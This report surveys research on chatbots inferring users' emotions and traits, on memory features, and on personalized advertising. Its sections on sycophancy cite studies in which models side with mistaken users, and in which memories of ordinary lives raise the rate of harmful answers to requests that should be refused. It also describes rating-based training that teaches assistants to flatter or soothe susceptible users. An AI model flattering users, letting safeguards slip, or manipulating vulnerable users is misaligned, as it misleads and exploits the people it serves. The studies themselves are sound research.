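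In one study, models that judged emotion from speech agreed much better with outside raters than with the speakers' own reports. El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, trained models on listeners' ratings of podcast speech and tested them on recordings of people talking about themselves. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is none. The voice model scored 0.48 against outside raters on how calm or excited speakers were, but only 0.03 against the speakers' own reports. Scores against self-reports of how positive or negative speakers felt were mostly around 0.3.

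Human raters did no better on these recordings. Their agreement with the speakers was about zero for excitement and 0.3 for positivity. But when speakers talked about things that mattered to them, a language model reading the transcript reached an agreement of 0.8 for positivity. This suggests that an assistant can judge a user's feelings much better from their account of a father's illness than from their tone of voice while asking for a recipe.

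Written text gives similar results. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compared emotion labels from human readers and language models with those of the people who wrote the posts. Agreement with the writers was between 0 and 0.45 for both groups, where 0 is chance, though the models did better than the humans on most emotions. In the customer-service chats of *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), agreement between participants and outside labelers averaged 0.21. Participants often reported fear or relief that the labelers missed.

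In controlled conditions, emotion readings from wearables have closely matched people's own reports. In a second dataset that Hagos and colleagues used, 48 people rated their feelings after watching video clips. The best model distinguished high from low arousal 92% of the time and positive from negative feelings 90%.

Recognizing emotion in daily life was much harder. Kunc and colleagues tested a model on smartwatch pulse data from 24 people, who answered questions such as whether they had felt an intense emotion a few minutes earlier. The model did almost five times as well as simple baselines at recognizing physical activity, but no better than naive guessing at detecting intense emotion in someone new. The comparison with the video clips isn't entirely fair, because this model had only a pulse signal. Also, an app chose many of the moments because an earlier detector had flagged possible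 strong emotion, so the calm moments in the test may have been unusually hard to recognize.

Data from the same person's earlier days helped most. This supports Picard's idea of a computer that learns its owner's signals, but it also means a provider has to collect labeled emotional data from each user before the readings become useful.

### What ordinary text gives away

An assistant might infer more than emotion. For *Situated, Dynamic, and Subjective*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 26 people who work on AI products to design features based on "theory of mind", the ability to infer what others think, want or intend. These features would have to detect passing states such as frustration with the AI or hesitation over a purchase. Existing tests are a weak guide to whether models can do this. Critics point out that many use invented, static stories about other people. A user's intentions,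 however, change during a conversation, partly in response to what the assistant does.

Lasting traits and circumstances are easier to infer, and inferring them requires no sensor. In 2015, Park and colleagues' *Automatic Personality Assessment Through Social Media Language* predicted people's answers to personality questionnaires from their Facebook posts, with correlations of around 0.4. In 2018, Eichstaedt and colleagues' *Facebook Language Predicts Depression in Medical Records* used posts written before a diagnosis to distinguish patients who had depression in their records from those who didn't. The predictions scored 0.69, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

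Those systems needed training on thousands of posts or data from many patients. By 2023, a general language model could do something similar without special training. Staab and colleagues' *Beyond Memorization* gave GPT-4 comments from Reddit and asked it to infer details such as the writer's location, age and income. Its first guess was right about 85% of the time, judged against labels from people who had studied the profiles. A mention of a "hook turn", an unusual traffic maneuver, was enough to suggest Melbourne.

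Models have improved greatly since then, and people often tell a chatbot more than they would post in public, so an assistant can probably infer more today. If Ines asks for a bus route to a particular hospital and then for a low-salt recipe, the assistant has a fair idea of where she lives and some evidence about her family's health, though it could be wrong about whose health is involved.

### Why most alarms can be false

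Suppose a detector flags 80% of distressed users (its *sensitivity*) and correctly leaves 90% of the others unflagged (its *specificity*). If 5% of 1,000 users are distressed on a given day, the detector flags 40 of those 50 users and wrongly flags 95 of the other 950. Of its 135 alarms, 40 are correct, or about 30%.

On a crisis line where half the callers are distressed, 89% of the same detector's alarms would be right. Many test sets have a mix closer to the crisis line's than to that of ordinary users. Kunc and colleagues had 1,475 intense moments and 1,591 others, and Hagos and colleagues split the video clip ratings at the midpoint, so about half counted as high. Accuracy of 90% on such a test is a poor guide to how many alarms would be right in daily use.

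Checking more often causes more false alarms. If the detector ran once a day and its errors were independent, a user who was fine all week would have a 52% chance of at least one false alarm. Real errors are likely to cluster in the same people, because the detector will misclassify someone with a flat voice or a reserved face as distressed day after day. Fewer people would then get false alarms, but those who did would get many.

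Whether 30% is good enough depends on what the assistant does next. If Ines is fine, asking her how she is does little harm, but messaging her brother could do more. The ten distressed users the detector misses also matter, especially if the provider relies on it.

### Errors and leverage

When an assistant misreads its user, it gives the wrong kind of help. If it mistakes Ines's concentration for anger, it might shorten its answers or hold back a warning about her pension, and she would have no way of knowing why. If it showed her its reading, as Picard proposes, she could at least correct the mistake.

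Better accuracy would reduce such errors, but it would also give the assistant more leverage over its user. An assistant that could tell when Ines was hesitating over a purchase could explain the terms she was unsure about, or it could choose that moment to press her to buy. Both uses depend on the same reading of her state of mind, so personal data that makes the reading more accurate improves both.

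Manipulation can also work with less accuracy than help requires. About 30% of the users flagged by the distress detector are distressed, six times the share among all users. That is poor grounds for contacting someone's family, but it is useful to a company that wants to sell things to people at a low moment, because a badly timed offer to the other 70% costs the company almost nothing. An assistant may not need to identify emotions at all, since physiological data can change how persuasive a system is even if no one has shown that it reads feelings correctly.

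## What do chatbots remember about people, and how does it change their answers?

Most of the information a chatbot has about a user comes from what that person types. A feature called *memory* stores facts or summaries about the user and adds them to later conversations. This saves people from repeating themselves, but in several experiments published in 2026 it also made models more likely to side with users who were wrong.

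### From a remark to a prompt

A conversation doesn't immediately change the language model, so anything the model uses from an earlier chat has to be supplied as text alongside the user's new message. That takes four steps: extraction, storage, retrieval and insertion.

Suppose Ines mentions in March, while asking for a recipe, that her father is ill and has to avoid salt. In the extraction step, a model reads the chat and writes a short note, such as "Ines's father is ill and avoids salt". Systems then store the note in different ways. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial memory systems that developers can connect to a chatbot. Mem0 keeps plain-text notes, Zep arranges them in a graph of connected facts, and MemOS adds details such as the period a fact applies to.

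In June, Ines asks for ideas for a family dinner, and the system has to find the relevant notes. A common method converts her request and every stored note into lists of numbers, called embeddings, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then compares the lists:

similarity = (q · h) / (|q| |h|)

Here q is the list for the request and h is the list for a note. The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of entries in the same position. The bottom is the product of the two lists' lengths when each is drawn as an arrow. A score of 1 means the arrows point the same way, and a score near 0 means the texts have little in common. If the request were (3, 4), a note at (4, 3) would score 24/25, or 0.96, and a note at (4, −3) would score 0. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries.

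Finally, the system inserts the best few notes into the prompt, often with an instruction to personalize the answer. Ines sees only her question and a suggestion for a low-salt stew.

### Lists, archives and profiles

ChatGPT uses a list of saved memories, an archive of past chats and a profile that summarizes them. The archive helps it answer follow-up questions. In an example from The Decoder, a user asks whether a camera accessory is compatible, and ChatGPT can refer to an earlier conversation about the camera.

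At first, ChatGPT had only saved memories. OpenAI says ChatGPT wrote these during a conversation in response to strong cues, and they tended to go stale. On April 10, 2025, it began to draw on all of a user's past conversations, according to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*. A background process that OpenAI calls "dreaming" goes through the chat history and selects what to keep. A new version, launched in June 2026, also updates memories as time passes (Gangwar, 2026, *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you*). For example, it might update a memory of Ines's planned July trip once the trip is over.

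Newer kinds of memory are harder to inspect. Ines could read a list of saved facts in a minute, but according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own*, OpenAI admits that users can't see all of the new profile. Removing information can also take more than deleting a chat. OpenAI warns that a saved memory made from the chat may remain, and that the same information can also be in the summary, archived chats, files and connected apps.

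### What ChatGPT had saved

The GDPR, Europe's data protection law, gives people the right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. Eighty regular ChatGPT users, recruited through a paid survey platform, used this right to get their chat histories and donated them to researchers. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found 2,050 saved memories in these histories, belonging to 65 of the 80 users.

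Users had asked for only 84 of these memories. ChatGPT had created the other 96% without a request. The researchers counted requests by searching users' messages for phrases such as "remember" and "note that". They may have missed some, because the examples they give are all English and 30 of the 65 users wrote mainly in other languages. Still, the true share of unrequested memories is probably very high. OpenAI's rules allow ChatGPT to save details that might be useful later without being asked. But the finding is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's description of saved memories as things the user explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember.

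About 28% of the memories contained personal data as the GDPR defines it, most often names and details of people's economic, social or cultural identity. About 7% contained data that the law protects more strictly, such as information about health or religion. But 54% of the users with memories had at least one of these stricter-protected memories, and 35% had one about their health. OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT not to remember sensitive information unless the user asks.

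Dash and colleagues also found psychological content in 52% of memories. One recorded that a user "has a fear of failure, particularly related to making major career decisions". Most of these memories were less intimate. Desires, a category that includes ordinary preferences and goals, appeared in 73% of them, and emotions in only 14%.

The most reassuring result, that 84% of memory content was grounded in what users had said, is weaker than it seems. It measures how many of a memory's words also appear in the user's history, which includes earlier memories written by ChatGPT. The overlap was 63% with the user's messages in the same conversation and 47% with the message that triggered the memory. Overlap is also a crude test, since a memory can reuse a user's words and still misrepresent what they meant.

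In a second test, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judged whether each memory followed from the conversation. It rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. One user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana", a fair guess that the user hadn't stated. Some of the apparently unsupported memories may have come from uploaded files that GPT-4o couldn't see. On this evidence, ChatGPT rarely invented facts about people, though 4% of this sample would still be about 80 memories.

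GPT-4o also labeled the personal data, and its labels matched human labelers' only 74% of the time, so the 28% is approximate. For psychological content, they matched 93% of the time. The sample was small, nearly three quarters male, and almost entirely from the United States and Europe. It covers only the saved memories of one product, so it can't show what the newer profiles contain.

Dash and colleagues trained other models to imitate how ChatGPT writes memories, then applied them to every message in their test data, not just those that had triggered a memory. The share of memories containing sensitive information rose from 28% to between 32% and 35%. This suggests that if a system took notes on every message, the share with sensitive information would rise only modestly, but the system would have far more notes.

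### Agreeing with the user

An accurate memory can still make an answer worse. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested two forms of it. In *agreement sycophancy*, the model is too affirming, for instance by telling Ines she was right to snap at a colleague when she wasn't. In *perspective sycophancy*, it mirrors the user's viewpoint too closely. For example, it might explain a pension reform from a left-wing perspective because it has inferred that Ines votes for the left, without telling her she is right.

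For two weeks, 38 American college students each asked a chatbot running on GPT 4.1 Mini about 90 everyday questions. The researchers then gave several models ten personal dilemmas, adapted from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. Each dilemma ended with a question like "Was I wrong?" An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the person had done anything wrong.

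The models answered with no context, with a student's full chat history, or with a memory profile that a model had distilled from that history. The changes are in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with chat history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
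| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

For the first three models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the complete conversations it was drawn from. Jain and colleagues suggest that the instruction to personalize that came with the profile may matter more than the information in it. Consistent with this, long chats that had nothing to do with the user also raised agreement, by 5 points for GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama.

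Perspective sycophancy depended more on what the model could infer about the user. The students rated how closely explanations of ten political topics matched their own views. Adding their chat history made no significant difference on average, but it did when the model could infer their politics. Ratings were about a quarter to half a point higher on a four-point scale when the model inferred a student's politics very accurately than when it could not infer them at all. GPT 4.1 Mini described the politics of 71% of students at least somewhat accurately, although few students had discussed politics with it.

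The profiles came from a simple prompt rather than a commercial memory feature, and answers were limited to 75 words, which leaves little room for both tact and criticism. GPT-4o graded the answers, and its grades matched the majority view of human judges 81.5% of the time. The exact increases may therefore not carry over to products, but a 45-point increase is too large to be explained by noisy grading.

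### When the correction goes missing

A test by Bensal and colleagues shows one way the harm happens. They simulated conversations in which a user insists on a mistaken view about science, medicine or a moral choice, and the assistant politely corrects it. A model later answered a multiple-choice question on the same subject. The researchers counted how often the model chose the user's wrong option on questions it could answer correctly on its own.

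If the model had the whole earlier conversation in front of it, that rarely happened. It happened far more often when a memory system had processed the conversation first. On the moral questions, for which the original dataset had strong agreement about the right choice, these percentages of initially correct answers flipped:

| Model | Whole conversation | Mem0 | MemOS | Zep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
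| GPT-5.2 | 6.1 | 41.0 | 34.6 | 17.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.6 | 40.2 | 22.3 | 15.9 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 6.4 | 55.3 | 47.9 | 21.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 16.2 | 69.8 | 61.1 | 31.8 |
| MiniMax 2.5 | 9.1 | 46.7 | 30.6 | 17.3 |

Mem0 did this with an average of only 1.3 memories, or 47 tokens (words and pieces of words), inserted per moral question. The effect was much smaller on science and medicine, where rates with a memory system ranged from 2.8% to 14.4%. One model, MiniMax, did slightly better with MemOS than with the whole conversation.

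Bensal and colleagues mainly blame extraction. Mem0 and MemOS extract memories mostly from the user's messages, so they save the user's mistake without the assistant's correction. For example, Ines might complain that her manager refuses every request for leave, and the assistant might point out that he approved two in the spring. If the system saves only her complaint, the next email it drafts for her will start from a false premise.

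Two further results support this explanation. For GPT-5.2 with Mem0, a firmer correction from the assistant barely changed the rate, which stayed above 40%. When the user admitted the mistake, the rate fell to 6.9%, because the admission came from the user and reached the notes. Accurate notes also improved answers. When the user had been right, Mem0 and MemOS corrected about 87% of the model's wrong moral answers, though this figure is very rough because GPT-5.2 initially got only about ten of the 200 questions wrong.

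The researchers then changed the memory system but not the model. Adding a warning that memories might contain misconceptions cut GPT-5.2's sycophancy rate with Mem0 from 41.0% to 26.5%. Replacing the notes with a summary that kept both sides of the conversation cut it to 12.8%, and the model did slightly better on a separate test of factual recall. Memory therefore doesn't have to cause this much sycophancy, although the summaries would probably get worse over months of use because they had no way of reconciling new information with old.

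### Personal details where they don't belong

Memory also changes answers when the user has no opinion for the model to agree with. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) ran a test called PRISK on 13 models, the newest being GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model answered with no information about the user, with a ten-item profile (including age, job, health and preferences), with memories retrieved from past chats, and with both the profile and the memories.

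PRISK measures sycophancy and two other problems. *Irrelevant personalization* means mentioning the user's details in an answer that doesn't depend on them, such as bringup up Ines's father when calculating a percentage. *Preference narrowing* means leaving out options that would have been useful to the user. Each problem is scored from 0 to 100, where higher is better. The average model with both a profile and memories lost 46 points for irrelevant personalization, 42 for preference narrowing and 62 for sycophancy.

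Profiles caused most of the irrelevant personalization. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 100 for avoiding it with no user information, 99 with retrieved memories and 27 with a profile. One likely reason is that a retrieval system can leave out memories when a question doesn't need them, whereas a profile is included with every question. GPT-5.4 did much better with a profile, scoring 86. Accuracy on mathematics and general knowledge fell by at most 4.3%.

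Narrowing, in which a chatbot leaves out useful options because it has information about the user, may be the hardest of these problems for the user to notice. For each of 100 requests for advice, the researchers pooled the models' suggestions and had a model mark the ones that would be useful to a particular person. Human checkers agreed with about 84% of these labels. GPT-5.4 mentioned 87% of the useful options without a profile of the person and 34% with one. The omitted options varied with the person's gender, age and health.

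Lower coverage isn't always a loss, because a short, well-chosen list can be better than a long one. But people can't tell what was left out if they never saw it. Human raters' usefulness scores for the answers didn't track the measured changes, so user ratings would be a poor way for a provider to discover the problem.

Telling models to consider first whether they needed the personal information fixed the superficial problem, irrelevant personalization. Claude Haiku 4.5's score for avoiding it rose from 16 to 91. But the model's coverage of useful options rose only from 31% to 39%, compared with 83% when it had no information about the user.

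### Harmless memories and harmful requests

Memories can also weaken a model's refusals. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared models with and without memories on requests that a model should refuse, such as those involving abuse or financial crime. The memories described ordinary lives and contained nothing harmful. The average rate of harmful answers rose in every combination of five models and five memory designs. For GPT-4o it rose from 14.5% to between 24.5% and 29.3%, and for DeepSeek-V3.2 from 9% to between 21% and 31%.

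Guo and colleagues call it *intent legitimation* when a user's innocent background makes a dangerous request look like part of an innocent plan. The rate rose mainly when the memories and the request shared a theme, so the subject of the memories mattered more than their amount. In one small model, memories also shifted the internal representation of harmful requests toward that of harmless ones.

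The danger varied by user. When the researchers reworded requests to suit each simulated user, the rate rose most for a woman who had lost people close to her and relied on the assistant for emotional support, and least for a man whose chats were mostly about daily routine. This is worrying because an assistant's safeguards may work worst for the people who confide in it most.

A short reminder not to let personal information justify an unsafe request largely restored the assistant's refusals. With GPT-4o-mini and the memory system MemOS, harmful answers fell from 28.7% to 19.6%, below the 23.1% without memory. With A-Mem, another memory system, the reminder helped less and made the assistant noticeably worse at using its memories for ordinary questions.

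### Is memory to blame, or training?

Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to rate agreement highly. Jain and colleagues note that earlier research often traces sycophancy to this training. Their baseline results fit that account. Before GPT 4.1 Mini knew anything about the user, it failed to suggest any wrongdoing in 73% of cases, which memory can't explain.

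Training alone can't explain the rest, because GPT-5.2 went from flipping 6% of its moral answers to flipping 41% when only the text it was given changed. How a system presents that text also matters. In another of Bensal and colleagues' comparisons, the same conversation produced sycophantic answers 12.6% of the time with a minimal prompt and 21.4% when the prompt presented the conversation as memories.

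The most plausible explanation is that training makes a model prone to agree with users, while memory supplies the views to agree with and often an instruction to use them. When Wang and colleagues reversed the preference in a user's profile, 94.8% of the sycophantic answers reversed too, so those answers depended on the preference in the profile rather than on a fixed bias toward either option.

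If that is right, better training should help, and GPT-5.1's steadiness in Jain and colleagues' test suggests that it can. But that steadiness may not extend to other tests. GPT-5.4, a later model, fell from 76 to 10 on PRISK's sycophancy scale when given a profile. PRISK's profiles state what the user prefers, which probably influences a model more than a general description of a student's habits.

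Memory designs are just as hard to rank. Mem0 did worst in Bensal and colleagues' moral test, but in Guo and colleagues' experiments it caused the smallest increase in harmful answers for four of the five models. Guo and colleagues attribute this to its more abstract notes, which contain less detail that could make a harmful request seem acceptable. The notes' brevity may also be why they lose the assistant's corrections. A provider that tested for only one of these problems could easily choose the design that is worse for the other.

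None of these experiments varied the training. To separate the two causes properly, researchers would need to test versions of the same model trained with and without human ratings, each with and without memory. Newer models have come out since these tests, so the rates for current chatbots may be quite different.

Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives OpenAI's published figures for its upgraded memory. Between 2025 and 2026, factual recall rose from 67.9% to 82.8%, and adherence to users' preferences rose from 55.3% to 71.3%. These figures don't show whether the upgrade makes answers better, because an assistant that accurately recalled a user's low opinion of her manager, and wrote every email to suit it, could do well on both measures.

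## When does knowledge of a user turn from help into exploitation?

In the pension example, knowing whether Ines was tired was worth up to 3.5 points to her, because her assistant used that knowledge to pick a better evening. The sensor's readings could not have made her worse off on average, since the assistant could always ignore them. More generally, free information may be useless to someone who reasons well and acts for their own ends, but it can't make them worse off on average.

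That guarantee covers only the person whose goals the information serves. A seller who learns that Ines is tired can't expect to lose by knowing it either, but the seller will choose whatever earns the most profit, and that choice may leave her much worse off.

### A seller who can tell when people are tired

Suppose a company sells a bad insurance policy through an assistant. The company gains 5 points from each sale, and the buyer loses 20. The company also loses 1.5 points with each pitch, perhaps because pitches annoy people and some of them leave. Of the users, 70% are alert and accept the offer 10% of the time. The other 30% are tired and accept it 60% of the time.

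If the company can't tell who is tired, a pitch succeeds 25% of the time (0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 60%) and brings in an average of 1.25 points. That is less than a pitch costs, so the company makes no pitches and nobody loses anything.

If the company can tell which users are tired, it expects 3 points from pitching to a tired user and only 0.5 from pitching to an alert one. It therefore pitches only to tired users and makes an average profit of 0.45 points per user. Tired users lose an average of 12 points each, which is 3.6 points per user when averaged over all users.

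The result depends heavily on what a pitch costs:

| Cost of a pitch | Who gets pitched without sensing | Who gets pitched with sensing | Average user's loss without sensing | Average user's loss with sensing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Everyone | Everyone | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | Everyone | Tired users | 5 | 3.6 |
| 1.5 | Nobody | Tired users | 0 | 3.6 |
| 3.5 | Nobody | Nobody | 0 | 0 |

When pitching costs the company 1 point, it pitches to everyone even without sensing who is tired. Sensing then reduces users' total loss, because the company stops pitching to alert users, who had been losing 2 points each. Tired users still lose 12 points, and all of the loss now falls on them. Sensing does add to the harm when pitching to everyone would cost the company more than it earned, which is plausible for an assistant that people would abandon if it kept trying to sell them things.

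The company can profit without a very good sensor. With the 80% sensor from the pension example and a cost of 1.5 points, it makes a profit of 0.22 points per user, about half of what it would make with perfect sensing. The average user still loses 3.16 points, 88% as much as under perfect sensing.

Companies may already have done something similar. In an introduction to Bogen's *Personalized AI is rerunning the worst part of social media's playbook*, the policy researcher Helen Toner writes that Facebook used data to identify when users felt worthless or vulnerable and sold that information to advertisers. She gives the example of a teenage girl who is offered beauty products after deleting a selfie.

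The example assumes that the company can find a group who accept bad offers much more readily. Experiments on persuasion give a better idea of how far personal data makes that possible. The example also assumes that tired users don't wonder why they are getting the offer. If they knew that the company pitched only to people it thought were tired, getting the pitch would be a good reason to say no.

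### False appeal that fades and false appeal that lasts

*When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2025) presents an economic model of online platforms that depends on the same kind of naivety. Instead of tired users, the model has a platform that knows which products will seem better than they are.

*A Model of Behavioral Manipulation* (2023), the working paper behind the article, describes a platform that offers a user one product at a time. Each product is either good (worth 1) or bad (worth 0). A user who keeps buying a bad product normally gets bad news about it eventually. But some bad products are "glossy", meaning that an attractive feature or a hidden cost delays the bad news. The platform always charges exactly what the user believes the product is worth, so the user expects to break even.

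Say Ines gives each of two products a 50% chance of being good, and half of all bad products are glossy. She would pay 0.50 for either. A platform with data on similar customers can tell that one product is glossy and therefore bad. The other isn't glossy, so it can't be among that half of bad products, and its chance of being good rises to 67%. Ines starts with an average gain of 0.17 if the platform offers her the second product, but loses 0.50 if it offers her the glossy one.

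When gloss fades quickly, the platform earns more by offering Ines the second product, because bad news would soon end sales of the glossy one. The platform acts for profit, but its superior information still makes her better off, which Acemoglu and colleagues call the *helpfulness effect*.

In the *manipulation effect*, long-lasting gloss makes the glossy product the safer one for the platform to sell. The other product has a one-in-three chance of being bad, and if it is, Ines may find out soon. With the glossy product, she sees nothing wrong for a long time and grows more confident in it, so the platform can raise the price. If the gloss never faded, she would end up paying close to 0.67 for something worth nothing.

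Users are better off on average if gloss fades fast enough and worse off if it lasts long enough, while the platform's profits rise in both cases. The theorems don't cover what happens in between.

An assistant that recommends restaurants is therefore probably safer than one that recommends pensions, even if the same company runs both and takes a commission on each. Ines will know by the end of the meal whether the restaurant was good, but a pension plan with a low first-year fee and a high exit charge could look like a good choice for twenty years.

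More products can make matters worse. If each product has a 25% chance of being glossy, as in Ines's case, the chance that a platform has at least one glossy product is 44% with two products and 94% with ten. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that when gloss lasts, adding a product raises the platform's profit and lowers users' welfare, provided that the platform already has enough products and users have little idea in advance which ones are good. Otherwise, a glossy product might look too unpromising to be worth pushing.

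In the model, users' only behavioral bias is that they don't realize the platform can identify glossy products. If they did, they could treat any unexpected recommendation as a sign of manipulation. The platform would then be unable to use its information at all, and users would lose the helpful recommendations as well as the harmful ones.

Acemoglu and colleagues assume a single platform that identifies gloss perfectly, although they say the main results still hold if it makes some errors. They don't test the model on data. The most useful lesson for assistants may be that the platform learns what is glossy from other people who resemble the user, so Ines could share very little about herself and still be easy to mislead.

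### Approval without benefit

An assistant can exploit users without anyone at the company intending it. Suppose developers train an assistant to give either frank or soothing answers, whichever users rate more highly. Alert users approve of frank answers 80% of the time and soothing ones 50% of the time. Tired users approve of frank answers 40% of the time and soothing ones 90% of the time. A frank answer is worth 2 points to any user, and a soothing one is worth nothing.

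If the assistant can't tell who is tired, frank answers get higher average approval than soothing ones (68% to 62%), so training makes it frank with everyone. If it can tell, training makes it frank with alert users and soothing with tired ones. Average approval rises to 83%, but the average benefit falls from 2 points to 1.4. The new sensor would look like a clear improvement on the developers' charts. Researchers have seen language models learn to single out a few susceptible users in a similar way, and this behavior is hard to spot in averages.

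The same thing could happen to real chatbots, since companies train them partly on people's ratings. Carroll, Foote and colleagues argue in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) that without special precautions, this training can teach a model to win raters over by any available means, including flattery, sounding authoritative and leaving out information. This is their interpretation of existing research, not the result of a new experiment, but it fits the sycophancy chatbots show even without memory.

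Judging the assistant over a longer period solves some problems. Clickbait raises clicks today but makes people trust the site less, so a system judged only on the next click will choose it, while one judged over a longer period may not. Carroll and colleagues note that this was one reason YouTube explored longer time horizons for its recommendations.

But a longer horizon also gives a system more time to influence a user slowly and benefit from the change. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want them if he became a conspiracy theorist. The first time the system shows him one, he scores it −100. After that he is a believer and scores each one +100. Over two steps the scores cancel out, but over three or more the total is positive, so a system that maximizes the sum of his scores as he gives them will always convert him.

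### When the assistant changes what people want

Bob is a harder case than Ines because he may never regret anything, while she will regret buying her insurance policy when she understands what it does. Carroll and colleagues make the same point with Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. It isn't clear which request the assistant should follow.

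Now suppose that developers trained Alice's assistant to maximize her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than nagging her to eat vegetables. She ends up eating badly and feeling fine about it, which would have horrified her before the assistant influenced her.

This is a problem for reflective benefit as well as immediate approval. If the assistant has changed what people care about, it has partly shaped their later judgement of its advice. Carroll and colleagues think that relying only on people's final judgement could encourage an assistant to influence them even more than adding up their reactions along the way would, because it gives no weight to what they wanted earlier.

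Relying on the person's original wishes has other drawbacks. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will try to keep him one, even if he starts to have doubts. Following original wishes can also make people miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet but would hate being one. An assistant that followed his original wish would push him to become a poet and stay one.

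Carroll and colleagues compare eight such standards and find serious flaws in all of them. The most cautious, which they propose themselves, allows only actions that every possible version of the person would consider at least as good as having no assistant. That would rule out converting Bob. But a person's possible selves can disagree so much that the standard permits only doing nothing, as in Bob's case.

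Influence can also be the purpose of a service, as when people go to a teacher or therapist partly to change how they think. If an assistant got Ines to enjoy running, which she currently hates, the scores could look just like Bob's, low at first and high afterwards. Most people would see that as help. Carroll and colleagues point out that the mathematics alone isn't always enough to distinguish good influence from bad, and that the answer can depend on the circumstances the numbers describe.

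Carroll and colleagues use tiny examples with made-up scores, which show what could go wrong but not how often it does. They are cautiously optimistic, since people manage to help each other acceptably without any theory of whose preferences should count. That seems reasonable for a friend, but a company's assistant has millions of users, and the company needs to earn money from them, some of which now comes from advertisers.

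### Advertising in chatbots

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on February 9, 2026, for adults on its Free plan and its cheap Go plan. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company chose ads by matching them to the topic of the conversation and the user's past chats and past interactions with ads. Someone researching recipes might see an ad for a meal kit.

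OpenAI promised to label ads, keep them visually separate from ChatGPT's answers, and not let them influence those answers. It also promised to give advertisers only overall figures, such as numbers of views and clicks. During the test, ads could not appear near topics such as health, mental health or politics. Users can turn off personalization, pay for a plan without ads, or turn off ads on the Free plan in exchange for fewer messages.

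These promises address the risk that an advertiser will read Ines's chats and the risk that ChatGPT will recommend a bad pension because someone paid for it. They don't stop OpenAI from using what it knows about her to choose the ad beside the answer. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* reports that a separate system selects the ads, but that this system includes a language model that interprets the chat and picks out candidate ads.

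The terms for ad targeting vary by place. According to *ChatGPT-Werbung* (Cornelißen, 2026), OpenAI's privacy policy for the European Union requires OpenAI to get the user's consent before using past chats for ads. Without consent, OpenAI can still use the current chat, location, device type and time of day. The time of day is some indirect evidence of whether a user is tired.

Advertisers can also target users with information they already have. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Ads Can Target Users by Email, Phone Number and Android ID* (2026) summarizes tests by 404 Media, which found that an advertiser can upload a list of email addresses or phone numbers for OpenAI to match to ChatGPT users. OpenAI says that targeting the people on a list requires at least 25,000 matched users and that advertisers can't see who matched. This makes it difficult to target one person, but an advertiser could presumably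 still target people in debt if at least 25,000 of those on its list matched.

OpenAI's advertising business has grown quickly. EconoTimes reports that it operates in 89 countries and was earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year as of August 31. In September, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of "Sponsored Agents", which let people who click on an ad start a conversation with a chatbot sponsored by the advertiser. A promise that ads won't influence ChatGPT's answers offers little protection in these conversations, because the sponsored agent is itself part of the advertising.

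In *First Look at OpenAI Ads*, Battelle (2026) called the ads harmless enough when they first appeared but predicted that they would become far more sophisticated. Battelle pointed out that OpenAI had reserved the right to add new formats and new ways for businesses to interact with users. Sponsored Agents are an early example. However, OpenAI's published terms still include its promise about answers, and nothing in these sources shows that OpenAI has broken that promise.

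Meta separates chats from ads less strictly. It has used people's conversations with its AI to target ads since December 16, 2025, according to Proton's *Meta is using private AI chats for ads* (2025). Proton sells privacy products, but a review for Japan's communications ministry also found that Meta uses adults' chats this way, as reported in 日本時事新聞's *Meta AIとの会話を広告に使用* (2026).

*Meta now wants to use your activity from other websites* (Gangwar, 2026) describes a plan to personalize the answers of Meta's AI with data that other businesses share with Meta, which it previously used for ads. Users can turn off the personalization but not the data collection. If Ines browses for running shoes on another website, that could affect both the ads she sees and what Meta's AI tells her when she asks about getting fit.

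None of this shows that chatbot ads exploit people. Many ads are for things people are glad to have bought, and better targeting can mean more of those. The worry is that the system learns from immediate reactions. Pogorelec (2026), in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*, notes that OpenAI counts views and taps to judge how well its advertising works. A tap on a pension ad doesn't show whether the pension is a good one.

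### Do trust and subscriptions align interests?

OpenAI replies that it depends on users' trust. People use ChatGPT for important and personal tasks, and they would presumably stop if it misled them. In March, the company reported that ads had had no effect on its measures of consumer trust and that few people dismissed the ads. It also argues that ads pay for better free and low-cost versions, which benefits people who can't afford a subscription.

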